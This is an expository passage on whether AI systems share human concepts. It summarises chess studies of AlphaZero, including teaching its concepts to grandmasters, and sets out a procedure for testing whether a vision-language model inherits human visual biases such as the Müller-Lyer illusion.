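Chess, which people have a rich vocabulary for and machines play better than anyone, offers evidence both for and against the idea that machines share human concepts. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can still be predicted accurately from its activations. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers this fell to between 50% and 65%. The deeper layers may contain unfamiliar concepts, or they may have discarded information that is no longer needed to choose a move.

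### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to people. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task, and represented each one as a list of numbers in one layer of the network.

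1. **Finding candidates.** Before it moves, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations. The researchers recorded the network's activations along the continuation it preferred and along worse ones. They then searched for a v whose dot product with the activations was higher for the preferred continuation, while keeping as many of the numbers in v as possible at zero. If the activations are (3, 5) for the preferred line and (1, 5) for a worse one, only the first number distinguishes them, so v could be (1, 0). To favour advanced ideas, the researchers used positions on which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed.
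2. **Checking that another player can learn it.** For each candidate, they collected positions that illustrate it. They trained an early version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions, on some of them and tested it on the rest. They compared its progress with that of a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
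3. **Checking that it is new.** They tried to rebuild each v from patterns of activation in grandmasters' games, and then from patterns in AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1% of the candidates that were left.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then solved new puzzles. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

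| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king. The plan was then to retreat the bishop to the grandmaster's square. The weakness made it worthwhile to give up the queen for two less valuable pieces several moves later. Each step is familiar to chess players, but the combination goes against principles that people learn early. In another puzzle for the same concept, one of the grandmasters called an idea useful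 but "not natural". Schut and colleagues describe the concepts only roughly and warn that their descriptions may be incomplete.

The study is small, and each grandmaster worked on different concepts. The later puzzles may have been easier by chance. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for surprising moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have tested this, much as the random positions did for the student network. The researchers had kept only concepts that a weaker player could learn from examples, so the results don't show how many of AlphaZero's other concepts people could learn.

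An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's own move, so the scores also measure how well experts can anticipate the program. Using their own judgement, four of the best players in the world chose its move a quarter of the time. After seeing a few examples, they chose it nearly half the time, so it seems people can learn some unfamiliar concepts without words for them, though even these players still missed more than half of the moves.

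### A procedure for forecasting

These results suggest that a forecaster should use a human bias as a hypothesis about the machine and test it before relying on it.

1. Identify the likely source of the bias in people, and list anything else that could produce or prevent the same error in the machine.
2. Find out which of these sources the machine has.
3. Test it on altered inputs for which the possible sources would lead to different answers, and on control inputs without the feature that should cause the bias.
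4. Where possible, compare what its internal representations contain with what it answers.

An engineering firm might want a vision-language model to identify the longer of two parts in a technical drawing. Such drawings often mark a length with a line that has an arrowhead at each end. If the arrowheads lie inside the measured space, the line looks like the half of the Müller-Lyer figure that people see as shorter. If the space is too narrow, the arrowheads go outside it and point inwards, like the fins on the half that people see as longer. An engineer who knows the illusion might therefore expect the model to underestimate the first kind of line and overestimate the second.

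A model could judge lines with outward fins to be longer, as people do, because its visual network distorts lengths or because it has learned from text that such lines look longer. It could instead ignore the lines and read the numbers printed beside them, which would prevent the illusion but cause errors wherever a number is wrong or the drawing is not to scale. It could also miss small differences because its software shrinks the drawing. Shrinking a drawing from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000 reduces a 6-pixel difference to 1.5 pixels.

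The firm can easily check some of these sources. It can see whether its drawings have printed lengths and find out what size of image the model receives. It can also ask the model to name a plain Müller-Lyer figure, then see whether the model mentions the illusion when describing a drawing. It is harder to establish in advance whether the visual network distorts lengths, so that has to wait for the tests. The table shows what the firm would expect from each source.

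| Source of the answers | Arrowheads swapped between two equal lines | Arrowheads replaced by plain ticks | Printed lengths changed | Drawing enlarged before shrinking becomes a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted lengths in the visual network | the favoured line changes | the bias disappears | no effect | little effect |
| A rule about fins learned from text | the favoured line changes | the bias disappears | no effect | little effect |
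| Reading the printed lengths | no effect | no effect | the answers follow the numbers | little effect |
| Loss of detail | no effect | the errors remain | no effect | fewer errors |

The first two rows are identical, so the firm would also have to vary the angle of the arrowheads, as with the Müller-Lyer figure itself, to separate a distortion from a learned rule. It should include lines that have arrowheads and really differ in length, to catch a model that always answers "the same".

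The number of different drawings matters too. With 400 of them, a measured rate near 50% is uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way. Asking about one drawing 400 times gives a precise result for that drawing only.

If the firm has access to the model's internals, it can fit a linear probe that estimates length from the visual network's output. It should fit the probe on lines that end in ticks and apply it unchanged to lines with arrowheads, so that the probe can't learn to correct for the bias. If the estimates shift with arrowheads, the visual network probably represents those lengths differently. The extra ink could also cause a shift, so the firm would need to rule that out by adding short strokes that don't form arrowheads. If the estimates stay accurate while the model's answers are wrong, the error more likely arises after the visual network, as it may in the Watanabe illusion.

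Before any tests, a forecaster could reasonably expect that when a drawing has printed lengths, the model's answers will follow them and the human illusion will hardly matter. When a drawing has no printed lengths, the forecaster could expect errors mainly where the lengths differ only slightly, with only modest confidence that those errors will follow the direction of the illusion. Testing could quickly overturn either forecast.

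The firm should also have engineers judge some of the same drawings. If error consistency is low, the engineers should check the model's answers on drawings they find easy as well as those they find hard. With the figures from the 1,000-picture example, checking only the hard drawings would miss three quarters of the model's errors.

### If the model changes next month

Developers replace their models every few months, so a forecast based on results from a single model may be out of date before anyone can use it. For example, the errors of image networks became more like people's when training datasets grew, so a firm's measurements of an older network would have been wrong for the newer one.

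Forecasts based on the source of a bias should last longer, because a new model may have the same sources of bias as the old one. If the updated model still receives shrunken drawings, it still lacks the lost detail. But if it can now write a program that counts pixels, it may no longer use its visual network to judge lengths, and the old forecast would fail even though that network is the same. So the firm should ask what has changed in the training data, input size and available tools. Developers often don't disclose their training data, which leaves the altered and control drawings as the main evidence.

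Those drawings are reusable, so testing a new model can take much less work than testing the first. Wu and colleagues designed their collection for reuse by converting each experiment into a standard format, so that it can be run on new models and new human participants. Converting an experiment takes about an hour on average.

The researchers also found that, over two years, models' match with people improved far less than their scores on tests of mathematics, science and coding. Larger models matched people better, but among models with public weights, a later release date made no clear difference for text or images after accounting for size. A newer model of the same size may therefore be more capable without being any easier to predict from human answers.
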